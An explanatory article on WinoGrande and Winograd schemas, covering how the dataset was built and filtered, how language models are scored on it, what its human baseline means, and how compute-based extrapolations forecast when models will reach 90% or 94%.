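# Forecasting when AI will reach benchmark thresholds: WinoGrande, saturation and AI timelines

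## Winograd schemas, WinoGrande and how language models are scored

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Scores tend to rise with each generation of models, so forecasters extend the trend to estimate when a model will cross a chosen threshold, such as 90% or the average human score. Some also treat the crossing as evidence about when AI will match people at most kinds of work. Forecasters have used WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 short problems from 2019, for both purposes. In each problem, a model must choose which of two people or things a gap in a sentence refers to, and most adults find the answer obvious.

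### The Winograd Schema Challenge

WinoGrande copies an older kind of test item. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Grammar allows "it" to mean either object, but readers choose the trophy because an object that is too big won't fit in a container. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque named such pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair in 1972 about councilmen, demonstrators and a refused permit.

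The pairing is meant to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun gives the same answer to both versions of the sentence, so it gets one right and the other wrong. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues point out in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that any clue that ignores the swapped word fails in the same way. If a test draws one version of each pair at random, all such rules score 50% on average.

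In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed these items as a replacement for the Turing test, which a machine passes if an interrogator cannot tell from typed conversation that it is a machine. They disliked how much that test depends on deception, since a machine has to invent details such as its height and parents to pass as human. Free conversation also lets a machine evade questions. In the Loebner competition, a reduced Turing test with five-minute conversations, winning programs relied on jokes and canned small talk, and two judges reading the same transcript might disagree. A schema has two possible answers, only one of them correct, so a program cannot change the subject and a computer can score the answers.

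They claimed only that a machine that passed would very probably be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people, and left aside whether it would really be thinking. They reasoned that the sentence does not contain the knowledge needed to resolve its pronoun, so the system must supply that knowledge itself. To protect this inference, they threw out items that word associations could settle. For example, a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant is unsuitable, since pills cannot be pregnant, and so is one about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast. The remaining items were intended to be "Google-proof", meaning that a large body of text would not help much in answering them.

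Ernest Davis wrote most of the Winograd schema collection by hand, at about three schemas an hour, and many researchers report results on its first 273 sentences. Six systems entered the only contest, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. Scores then climbed quickly with language models, which learn by predicting words in very large quantities of text. These models scored 63.7% on the 273 sentences in 2018, 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with 92% to 97% for people.

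Kocijan and colleagues, a group that includes two of the challenge's proposers, Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no surrogate for commonsense reasoning, let alone for intelligence. By their account, systems crossed the threshold without acquiring the common sense it was supposed to indicate. Annotators found that word association alone was enough to solve 37 of the 273 items, and copies of many items had leaked onto the web. Before these flaws were discovered, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem without making progress on understanding.

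### WinoGrande and its filter

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that models were exploiting unintended patterns in how people write test items. A writing habit that nobody would notice in a single item can give away the answer when it recurs across thousands. The researchers set out to build a much larger test and then use an algorithm to remove these patterns.

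The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 40 cents per pair of sentences. To keep the sentences varied, they assigned each worker a random how-to article and required a word from it in both sentences. The workers produced about 77,000 items. Three other workers then checked each item, and the researchers kept it if most of the three chose the intended answer, agreed that it was unambiguous and could not get it from the words next to the pronoun alone. About 53,000 items passed.

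The filter, AfLite (for "lightweight adversarial filtering"), then ran as follows.

1. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model of the time, on 6,000 of the items and discarded those. They used the trained model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 or so into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence.
2. They drew 10,000 items at random and trained a linear classifier, about the simplest kind there is, to guess from the embedding whether the first or the second option was correct. They tried it on all the items outside the draw, and repeated this 64 times with fresh draws.
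3. Each item received a score, the share of those guesses that were right. In the first round an item would collect about 50 guesses.
4. They removed the 500 items with the highest scores, provided that each score was at least 75%.
5. They went back to step 2 with what was left, and stopped when a round turned up fewer than 500 items to remove.

The idea is that a linear classifier cannot reason about the situation a sentence describes, so if it keeps getting an item right, the embedding probably contains a clue to the answer. In one discarded pair, William climbs the beginners' wall and Jason the advanced one because "he" was weak, or strong. The negative word goes with the negative half of the sentence, and a program can learn that pattern without knowing anything about climbing. In a pair that was kept, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time, or more, to get ready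 for school.

The filter's embeddings come from a RoBERTa model that had already trained on the task, and nothing in the procedure separates giveaways from items the model got right for good reasons. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that the filter does catch giveaways. Filtering a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another lowered model accuracy from 92% to 62%. Models trained only on the surviving third of the data did better on some outside tests built to expose shortcuts, in one case scoring 46.3% against 28.2%. On other outside tests, they improved only a little or did slightly worse. The filter therefore seems to remove real shortcuts, but probably removes other items too. It also defines "hard" relative to one model from 2019, which matters when interpreting later models' higher scores.

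AfLite left 12,282 items. Sakaguchi and colleagues split them into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation and 1,767 for the final test, then put about 31,700 of the rejected items back into the training portion, bringing the total to 43,972. The filter sometimes removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, so about a third of the surviving items have no twin, and the guarantee against shortcuts no longer holds for them. Kocijan and colleagues judge that WinoGrande's schemas are often flawed and fall well short of Levesque's rules.

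The new test was harder. Two older methods scored around 50%, no better than guessing. The best model, a RoBERTa trained on all 40,938 training items, scored 79.1%. People scored 94.0%, based on combining three workers' answers to each item. Given only the words near the gap, the same model scored 50.0%, so those words alone did not explain its higher score.

According to a footnote in the same paper, RoBERTa did no better than chance when trained on only the 9,248 filtered items, but it reached 74.7% when trained on 10,234 items from the unfiltered pool. Its 79.1% therefore depended partly on training items that the filter had removed as too easy.

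### Scoring by the probability of each option

A language model can take this test without writing out an answer. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, used this to answer schemas by replacing the pronoun with each option and choosing the version to which the model assigned the higher probability.

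They tried two ways of doing it. Full scoring takes the probability of the entire sentence. Partial scoring takes only the words after the option, given everything up to and including it:

score(option) = P(words after the gap | words before the gap, option)

In the trophy example, partial scoring compares the probability of "is too big" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". It did better than full scoring on the 273 items. Full scoring also includes the probability of the option itself, so a noun can win because it is more likely at that point, before the model reaches "big", the word that determines the answer. Partial scoring suits WinoGrande well because its items have a blank where the original schemas had a pronoun.

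The model gets the item right if the correct option has the higher score, however small the margin. A probability of 0.0041 against 0.0040 counts as much as 0.0041 against 0.0001. The model cannot abstain, so guessing earns 50% on average, and a model that could solve half the items and guessed the rest would score about 75%. On 1,267 items, the standard error of a score near 78% is about 1.2 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

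Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) note in *WinoWhat* that the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program, uses partial scoring. They say the method's main limitation is that it measures how naturally the rest of the sentence follows each option, which is not quite the same as the model's preference between the options.

Details of the test set-up can matter more than any of this. Google reported 83.7% on WinoGrande for its Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but Gevers and colleagues measured 66%. They measured 74% for the 9-billion-parameter version, eight points higher than for the larger model, which suggests that something went wrong in the run. For the largest Llama 2 model, the reported score and their measurement were much closer, at 80.2% and 78%. A forecaster who mixes scores from different testers can introduce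 errors of this size without noticing.

### Few-shot and fine-tuned, validation and test

RoBERTa scored 79.1% after fine-tuning, which means it was trained further on thousands of WinoGrande items before the test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested that model without fine-tuning. In few-shot testing, the model reads worked examples in its prompt, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments, and then answers a new item with no change to its parameters. One-shot testing allows one example, and zero-shot testing allows none.

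| System | Preparation on WinoGrande items | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 50% | |
| GPT-3 | zero-shot | 70.2% | Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | one-shot | 73.2% | Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | few-shot | 77.7% | Brown and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 79.1% | Sakaguchi and colleagues |
| T5 | fine-tuned | 84.6% | Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | few-shot | 87.5% | Gevers and colleagues |
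| People | majority of three workers | 94.0% | Sakaguchi and colleagues |

In 2020, the date at which a model would reach 80% depended on the kind of testing, because a fine-tuned model had already passed that score and GPT-3 had not. Brown and colleagues argue that one-shot or even zero-shot testing is the fairest comparison with people, who usually learn a task from an instruction and perhaps one example. Fine-tuning gives a model thousands of chances to pick up quirks of the dataset. That seems right for WinoGrande in particular, given what happened to RoBERTa without the rejected items.

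The scores in the table also come from different sets of items. WinoGrande's creators keep the answers to the 1,767 test items private, so getting a test score requires submitting predictions. Brown and colleagues found GPT-3 too large for most test servers and used the 1,267 validation items, whose answers are public. Many others have done the same, and Gevers and colleagues could not establish which set the developers of several well-known models had used. The two sets are about equally hard (RoBERTa scored 79.3% on validation and 79.1% on test, and people scored 94.1% and 94.0%), so the difference in items alone has little effect on comparisons, but the public validation answers can end up in training data.

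### Training compute and loss

Forecasters projecting these scores also refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Brown and colleagues estimate it as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and adjusting the parameters then takes twice as many operations. For GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The smallest of the seven other models in its family took 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less.

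Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Loss falls with compute C roughly as a power law, loss ≈ a × C^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to data. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, a little below one. Brown and colleagues extended this trend by two orders of magnitude beyond earlier work and saw only small deviations from it. GPT-3's WinoGrande scores also rose fairly smoothly with model size, but the power law predicts only loss, so forecasters have to use the scores of existing models to estimate how accuracy depends on loss.

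## What a human-level score means

A model reaches human level on a benchmark when it scores at least as high as the human baseline, which is the score a particular group of people got under a particular procedure. On WinoGrande, the baseline is 94%. A different group or procedure would have set a different threshold, and a model would cross it on a different date.

Writers on AI use "human level" for at least four different things:

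- The average person's score, meaning what one typical person gets when working alone.
- The score of a pooled vote, in which several people answer each item and the majority's answer counts. WinoGrande's 94% is of this kind.
- The benchmark's ceiling, the highest score it can meaningfully register, given that some items are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.
- Human-equivalent skill, meaning the ability to work out what words refer to as reliably as a person does, in ordinary text as well as in test items. No benchmark score measures this directly.

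Human level can also mean the score of the best person. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares language models with 73 people at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. One person came first, Kimi K3 with web search came second at 94.5%, and several models beat the other 72 people. These models had therefore passed the average person but not the best one. The comparison is a little rough because every model labelled the whole dataset, while each person labelled only part of it. On the items that the top-ranked person had labelled, the best model scored only 89.9%.

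### Where the 94% comes from

Sakaguchi and colleagues report 94% accuracy for the majority answers of three crowd workers. An answer counts as correct if it matches the answer key, which records what the item's writer intended. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis on tests of this type, likewise describes a model's WinoGrande accuracy as agreement with a human annotator's labels. The human baseline therefore measures how often one group of people agrees with another.

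Every item had already passed a similar majority vote during validation, so reusing those votes would have given a human score of 100%. The 94% must therefore come from new votes, in which the majority rejected the previously accepted answer on about 6% of the items.

The order of these steps also accounts for some of the human vote's 15-point lead over the fine-tuned RoBERTa model. The researchers first discarded items that people tended to get wrong, then used their filter, AfLite, to discard items that were easy to guess using a 2019 model, and only then compared people with models.

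The vote doesn't reveal how well a single worker did, but some arithmetic narrows it down. If each worker is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, then at least two of three are right with probability

3p² − 2p³

Setting this to 0.94 gives p ≈ 0.85. Mistakes are not independent, however, since a confusing sentence tends to confuse everybody. If all three workers always made the same mistakes, each would score 94%, the same as the vote. A typical worker therefore probably scored between 85% and 94%. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, so it may already have matched a typical person working alone, although it was 6.5 points below the official baseline.

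*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for individuals. The team translated the test set into Estonian by hand and repaired faulty items as they went. Two members then labelled all the items separately. One agreed with the answer key 95% of the time and the other 92%. The higher scorer marked 22 items as undecidable and the lower scorer marked 106, but they had only eight of these in common. These were careful people working on a cleaned-up test, so a crowd worker would probably do worse on the English original.

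Human baselines for the 273 older Winograd sentences also vary. A 2015 study reported a score of 92.1%, while Sakaguchi and colleagues' own workers scored 96.5%. The researchers' best model scored 90.1%, two points short of human level by the 2015 baseline and more than six points short by their own.

### The record of scores

Fine-tuned systems crossed the thresholds first. UNICORN, a model trained on five other commonsense tests before WinoGrande, passed 90% in 2021. Its accuracy on the public leaderboard was 91.2%, according to Kocijan and colleagues. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) lists 86.6% for WinoGrande alongside accuracy figures for other tests, but according to a footnote, the WinoGrande number is the area under a learning curve, which summarises the model's performance across training sets of different sizes, including very small ones.

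*ST-MoE* (2022) reports that a fine-tuned model with 269 billion parameters scored 96.1% on the validation set. That is two percentage points above the human vote on the same items, or about 25 more correct answers.

A fine-tuned model can score well without being very capable. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande*, a ranking compiled from published papers, lists a score of 90.5% for CompassMTL, a system with only 567 million parameters. That is three points higher than GPT-4 scored when given a few examples.

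OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits UNICORN and ST-MoE from its WinoGrande row. It gives 85.1%, from Google's PaLM, as the best earlier result, in a column that is supposed to include systems tuned for the benchmark. The same table lists ST-MoE as the record holder on a school science test, and the original ST-MoE paper reports that result a few rows away from its WinoGrande result. Anyone who took dates from OpenAI's table would conclude that no system had reached 90% by March 2023, although one had done so two years earlier.

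OpenAI obtained GPT-4's 87.5% by giving five worked examples to the base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. For multiple-choice tests, OpenAI showed the model all the options and asked it to pick a letter, whereas the widely used test program compares the probabilities of two completed sentences. Two scores labeled "few-shot" can therefore come from different procedures.

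Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports 88.5% for Claude 3 Opus, also with five examples. Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized model in that family, scored 75.1%, below GPT-3's 2020 score. Sonnet beat GPT-3.5 by nine points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, but trailed it by more than six on WinoGrande. A reversal that large probably comes more from how each company trained and tested its models than from how well the models understand pronouns.

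The Chinese company DeepSeek reported scores in 2026. A copy of its model card on the website AlphaNeural gives zero-shot results only for base models, and the highest is 81.5%, for the largest version of DeepSeek-V4.

| Date | System | Method | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa | fine-tuned | 79.1% | Sakaguchi and colleagues |
| 2021 | UNICORN | fine-tuned | 91.2% | Kocijan and colleagues |
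| 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | fine-tuned | 96.1% (validation) | *ST-MoE* |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | few-shot | 77.7% (validation) | Brown and colleagues |
| 2022 | PaLM | few-shot | 85.1% | OpenAI |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | few-shot | 81.6% | OpenAI |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | few-shot | 87.5% | OpenAI |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | few-shot | 88.5% | Anthropic |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | zero-shot | 70.2% (validation) | Brown and colleagues |
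| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 base | zero-shot | 78.9% | AlphaNeural |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro base | zero-shot | 81.5% | AlphaNeural |

With fine-tuning, a system passed 90% in 2021 and the human vote in 2022, but none of the scores in the table reaches either threshold without it. Whether fine-tuning counts matters to forecasters because 90% on WinoGrande is also one of the criteria in a well-known forecasting question about general AI.

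The few-shot scores in the table end in March 2024, which seems to reflect leading developers' loss of interest in the test rather than a lack of progress. In Anthropic's table from that month, the WinoGrande row is already blank for three of Google's Gemini models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the finished model with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about twenty tests, but not on WinoGrande. DeepSeek's zero-shot scores don't fill the gap, because a base model's performance without examples is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

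Websites that track benchmark records have the same gap. On October 21, 2026, AnotherWrapper (2026) still ranked Claude 3 Opus first on WinoGrande, more than two and a half years after its release. HyperAI ranks it sixth, behind five fine-tuned systems.

Given how much models have improved on harder tests since 2024, some model has quite likely passed 94% when given a few examples, but developers may not have published the score. Academic groups still run the test, and Ojastu and colleagues tested both proprietary and open models on it in 2025. Academic papers are therefore a better place than developers' reports to look for the first score above 94%, though the date would depend on whose test set-up one accepted.

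### Invalid items and the ceiling

Some WinoGrande items are flawed. While rewording the validation set, Gevers and colleagues removed 82 of its 1,267 items (6.5%) as invalid. They left another 22 out of their experiments because one annotator had doubts about them. Ojastu and colleagues found a similar rate in the test set, where 89 of the 1,767 items (5.0%) were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

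One ambiguous word can spoil an item. In one English sentence that Ojastu and colleagues discuss, the speaker prefers her own necklace to a friend's bracelet because one of the two "is cheap". Readers who take "cheap" to mean badly made will choose the bracelet as the answer, but those who like a bargain may choose the necklace.

AfLite may have made the problem worse. If an item has the wrong answer marked, a classifier that has learned the usual patterns will tend to choose the other answer, so the filter will tend to keep the item. The filter kept only about a quarter of all items, so if it had removed no faulty ones, a 5% fault rate after filtering would correspond to about 1.3% before.

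To see what ceiling follows, suppose that a model answers every sound item correctly. Let b be the share of bad items and a the share of those on which the model happens to match the key. Its score is then

ceiling = (1 − b) + a × b

| Bad items | Matches the key on all of them | On half | On none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 of 1,267 (removed by Gevers and colleagues) | 100% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| 104 of 1,267 (including the doubtful ones) | 100% | 95.9% | 91.8% |
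| 89 of 1,767 (found by Ojastu and colleagues) | 100% | 97.5% | 95.0% |

Each column suits a different kind of fault. On an ambiguous item, a model can only guess, so it will match the key about half the time. On an item with the wrong answer marked, a model that understands the sentence will always lose the point. But Gevers and colleagues also removed items for bad grammar or for being too easy to settle from word statistics, and a good model can still answer those. If the faulty items are a mixture of all three kinds, a ceiling of around 97% seems a reasonable guess. If a model guesses on 82 items, luck will typically move its total score by about 0.4 percentage points either way.

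ST-MoE's score of 96.1%, or about 49 errors on the validation set, provides a partial check. Even if all of those errors fell among the 82 removed items, the model matched the answer key on the other 33, so the lowest ceiling in that row cannot apply to it. Fine-tuning probably helps, because a model can learn from thousands of training items what this group of writers tends to have in mind.

These problems affect a forecast about reaching 98% but not one about reaching 90%, since even the lowest figure in the table is above 90%. A model could score 98% only by matching the answer key on most of the faulty items, so a forecaster who saw such a score should suspect that the model had memorised answers.

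The same arithmetic raises the human baseline from the official 94% to about 97% on sound items, if people were in effect guessing on the 82 invalid ones. The vote of three workers was wrong on about 75 validation items. Guessing would account for about 41 of those errors, leaving 34 on the 1,185 sound items.

### Matching the score and matching the person

In 2020 Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's results on a range of benchmarks towards human scores. A natural language processing researcher objected, in a comment on that work, that matching people's scores on such tests is a much weaker achievement than being equivalent to people.

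The objection is that people label test items with no wider context, no practical reason to favour one reading, and nothing to lose from a mistake. They agree on the clear items. On the rest, they disagree because they interpret the sentence or the instructions differently, which brings their score below 100%. Someone making the same judgement at work would have reasons for choosing one reading, and a model would have to respond to those reasons to match that person. An accuracy score doesn't capture this. It treats differences in interpretation as random noise, so a model that picks any plausible reading will score about as well as a person.

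On this view, the human score marks a noise limit, above which scores on the dataset don't distinguish a good model from a better one. Reaching that limit doesn't show that a model is reliable, because people were unreliable on the task as the test presented it.

The commenter's main example was a different kind of test, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another and sometimes split into two camps. WinoGrande should be less exposed to this problem because its validators rejected items they found ambiguous, but the counts of invalid items show that it is still exposed to some degree. A fine-tuned model could also score 94.1% on the validation set after learning the writers' habits well enough to match the key on 80% of the invalid items. It would miss only 16 of those, so its other 59 errors would fall on sound items, almost twice the roughly 34 that the human vote made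 there with the same overall score.

The commenter suggested two stricter tests, contrast sets and adversarial testing. A contrast set contains slightly changed versions of an item, to test whether the model's answer changes when it should. In adversarial testing, people search for items that humans agree on and the model gets wrong. A pair of Winograd schemas is already a small contrast set if a model must get both sentences right to earn the point. WinoGrande scores each sentence separately, and its filter broke up many of the pairs.

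Finnveden accepted that beating people on every question anyone could devise would be much harder than matching their average score, but he didn't think this mattered much for forecasting. People and machine-learning systems are designed so differently that each will be better at some things, more or less at random. By the time AI is better at everything, it will be vastly better at most things, and he cared more about when it would first surpass people at most things.

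Finnveden compared the situation to chess. Computers beat the best human players in the 1990s, but for a long time afterwards a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, so people must still have been better in some positions. A forecaster who waited for computers to outplay people in every position would have dated the computers' victory at least 20 years too late. Finnveden noted that the analogy is imperfect, because a chess program learns from winning and losing, while GPT-3 learned only by imitating human text.

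He also suggested that benchmarks understate models' abilities because their makers select difficult and ambiguous items. He guessed that a score of 90% on most benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary use. The NLP researcher doubted that people could learn much from short classification tasks about reliability at work, where people depend on knowing the rules and what is at stake. The researcher pointed out that a fine-tuned model had already roughly matched people on SuperGLUE, a popular collection of language tests, and that nothing like transformative AI had followed.

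The two positions are more compatible than they look. Finnveden is right that AI can matter a great deal while still losing to people on some items, and chess is a fair example. But his argument doesn't establish that a model is reliable if it matches the human score, and his 99% guess is the weakest part of the argument. WinoGrande's filter did select items that were hard for a 2019 model, which supports him. However, every model that Gevers and colleagues tested did worse on reworded sentences, and rewordings are common in ordinary use.

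## Projecting when a score will be reached

Forecasters usually predict when a model will reach a threshold score by estimating how much training compute it would need, and then when a developer will train a model with that much. Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), a much-cited example, starts from the scores that Brown and colleagues published for GPT-3 and seven smaller models of the same design.

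The obvious approach is to plot scores against model size and extend the trend. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a forum post from earlier in 2020, did this for 63 tests, mostly by eye. It projected that about half of the tested skills would improve little in larger models, and could not determine whether the WinoGrande curve was flattening. A commenter replied that accuracy can't exceed 100%, so every such curve must eventually flatten, and that some flat curves were already close to human level. Eight noisy points are also too few to distinguish a straight trend from one that is beginning to bend. Finnveden used the same eight points but built the accuracy ceiling into the calculation and replaced model size with a better measure.

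### From scores to a curve

Chance is 50% on WinoGrande and close to zero on an arithmetic test, so raw scores aren't comparable. Finnveden rescaled each one:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (assumed maximum − chance)

Where a human score was available, he set the maximum about five points above it. The human baseline for WinoGrande is 94%, so the maximum is 99%, and GPT-3's 77.7% becomes 27.7/49, or 0.57. He had no good data for translation, so he more or less guessed the maximum.

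He then sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and weighted each category equally in the average. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, over twice as many as a typical category, and scores on them jumped only in the largest models, so a plain average over benchmarks would have made overall progress appear to speed up. He admitted that equal weights have their own oddities, since a suite of eight language tests counts the same as one set of SAT analogies.

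Finnveden then plotted the normalised scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than was compute-efficient for the small ones. The small models are therefore unusually good for their size, so a trend against size would understate how much a larger, efficiently trained model gains. Using loss avoids this problem if models with the same loss get about the same scores, regardless of how they reached that loss. He called this the method's crucial assumption.

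Most categories rose at similar rates and looked fairly straight on this plot. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a test that people wrote to fool language models. On these, scores stayed almost flat across the smaller models and then rose suddenly for the largest ones.

Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves, because too few data points lay beyond the bend to show where it was. He fixed the S-curves to run from 0 to 1 with their steepest point at one half, and fitted only their steepness and horizontal position. He speculated that the lines would be too optimistic above 90% and that the S-curves were the better middle guess, though probably a little pessimistic, since the points still looked straight.

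### From loss to compute

To find the compute behind each loss, Finnveden used a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published at OpenAI earlier that year. It gives the loss L of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

L = ((N₀/N)^(α/β) + D₀/D)^β

N₀, D₀, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Adding parameters lowers the loss, but only up to the limit that the amount of text allows, and vice versa. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, each loss has a cheapest combination of the two:

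N ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2

D ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71

Multiplying these together and then by six gives a compute of about 3.4 × 10²⁸ / L^22.9. Because the exponent is so large, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 10%, and a 1% error in the loss required for a given score changes the compute estimate by about a quarter.

The scaling law was also uncertain. Kaplan's paper contained a second law, which predicted loss directly from compute, assuming unlimited text. The two laws contradict each other beyond about a trillion parameters, because the second predicts that a model can reach a given loss with less compute than it would need to read the required text once. Finnveden used the more pessimistic law. Using another set of constants from the same paper raised his final figures by a factor of two to five, which he treated as the minimum uncertainty in them.

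He concluded that near-optimal scores across the benchmarks would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought five to six orders would more likely than not be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software might reduce that by about one order of magnitude, even allowing for a shortage of text, and cheaper hardware could lower the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

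### Checks against PaLM and GPT-4

After larger models appeared, Finnveden revisited the projection in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). He added Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, to curves fitted only to the GPT-3 models. PaLM's average performance was right on trend. It scored below trend on Winograd-style tests, question answering and passage completion, and above trend on SuperGLUE.

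Finnveden attached little importance to the match because the average depends on arbitrary weights. Google also had two years of better methods to draw on, so PaLM should have beaten a curve based on 2020 models and was slightly disappointing by that standard. He added that he had never had a strong reason for choosing S-curves.

By then Kaplan's scaling law was also out of date. DeepMind had shown with its Chinchilla model that developers could get a lower loss from the same compute by training smaller models on more text. One reader overlaid the old and new curves and estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP could now do what would have taken 10²⁷. Finnveden replied that this method ignored a correction he had already made for the contradiction in Kaplan's laws, and that the two groups' loss measurements couldn't be compared directly. He agreed that the new law brought the benchmark scores closer, but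 couldn't say by how much.

In May 2023 he redrew the plots with Chinchilla's law, which has the form

loss = floor + 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

where the floor is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. GPT-4 could then go on the chart, though OpenAI had reported only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 fell below trend on WinoGrande and on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic. It was above trend on ARC, a set of school science questions, and as expected on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description. The average was again on trend, and again Finnveden had expected a little better because of improved methods.

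One reader concluded from the chart with GPT-4 that reaching an average of 95% of the assumed maximum would take less than two orders of magnitude more compute. That chart covered only four benchmarks, which is little evidence for revising a forecast. Finnveden preferred the chart without GPT-4, which covered many more benchmarks, and estimated from it that 90% would take about one order of magnitude more compute and 95% about three. The choice of chart therefore changed the estimated compute needed for 95% by a factor of more than ten.

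An average score that stays on trend, even as individual benchmarks land above and below their projections, is reassuring for forecasts of general progress. It is less useful for forecasting WinoGrande scores, because both PaLM and GPT-4 did worse on that benchmark than projected.

### A projection for WinoGrande

Two models are enough to try the method on WinoGrande. GPT-3, trained with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, scored 77.7% with few-shot prompting. GPT-4 scored 87.5%. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute, but Finnveden used an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the research group Epoch AI. By that estimate, GPT-4 used 1.8 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3.

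The usual S-curve is the logistic function, which becomes a straight line when scores are converted to log odds:

log odds = ln((score − 50) / (ceiling − score))

With a ceiling of 99%, the calculation runs as follows.

1. GPT-3's log odds are ln(27.7/21.3) = 0.26, and GPT-4's are ln(37.5/11.5) = 1.18.
2. The rise of 0.92 over 1.8 orders of magnitude is 0.51 per order.
3. A score of 90% has log odds of ln(40/9) = 1.49. This is 0.31 above GPT-4, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude.
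4. A score of 94% has log odds of ln(44/5) = 2.17. This is 0.99 above GPT-4, or about 1.9 orders.

Repeating this with other ceilings gives the following distances beyond GPT-4.

| Assumed ceiling | Orders of magnitude to 90% | Orders of magnitude to 94% | Compute for 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 99% | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 97% | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
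| 95% | 0.7 | 3.4 | 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Lowering the S-curve's ceiling from 99% to 95% hardly changes the forecast for reaching 90%, but it multiplies the compute needed to reach 94%, the human baseline, by about 30. The curve flattens as it nears its ceiling, so the last percentage point below it can take more compute than the previous five. If the ceiling is below 94%, the curve never reaches the human baseline, however much compute is used.

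A forecaster can't tell from the two scores which row is right. Finnveden's 99% comes from a rough allowance that he applied to many different tests, and the invalid items in WinoGrande suggest a figure nearer 97%. When the threshold is this close to the top, it would be better to spend an afternoon checking test items for errors than to refine the curve.

Small errors in the scores can also change the projection. GPT-4's result has a standard error of roughly one point. If its true score were 88.5%, the distance to 94% under a 99% ceiling would fall from 1.9 orders of magnitude to 1.5, and if it were 86.5%, the distance would rise to 2.5. OpenAI also tested the two models by different procedures, which could easily account for a point or more of the difference between their scores. A curve with two adjustable constants always passes through two points, so the fit can't show whether the curve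 is the wrong shape.

### Which curve to extend

Readers of the 2023 update raised the question of shape. One of them objected that S-curves don't extrapolate the performance of neural networks accurately, and recommended a broken neural scaling law instead. This is a chain of power laws joined by smooth bends. With a single bend, the error of a model trained with compute x is

error = a + b × x^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g × f)

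The error above the floor a falls as a power law, with exponent c well below the compute d and c + g well above it. The constant f controls how gradually the exponent changes. Such a curve can stay nearly flat and then drop, as errors on the arithmetic tests did, or improve quickly and then slow down. A logistic curve is much less flexible. It is symmetrical about its midpoint, so the speed at which small models rise above chance determines how quickly large ones will approach the ceiling.

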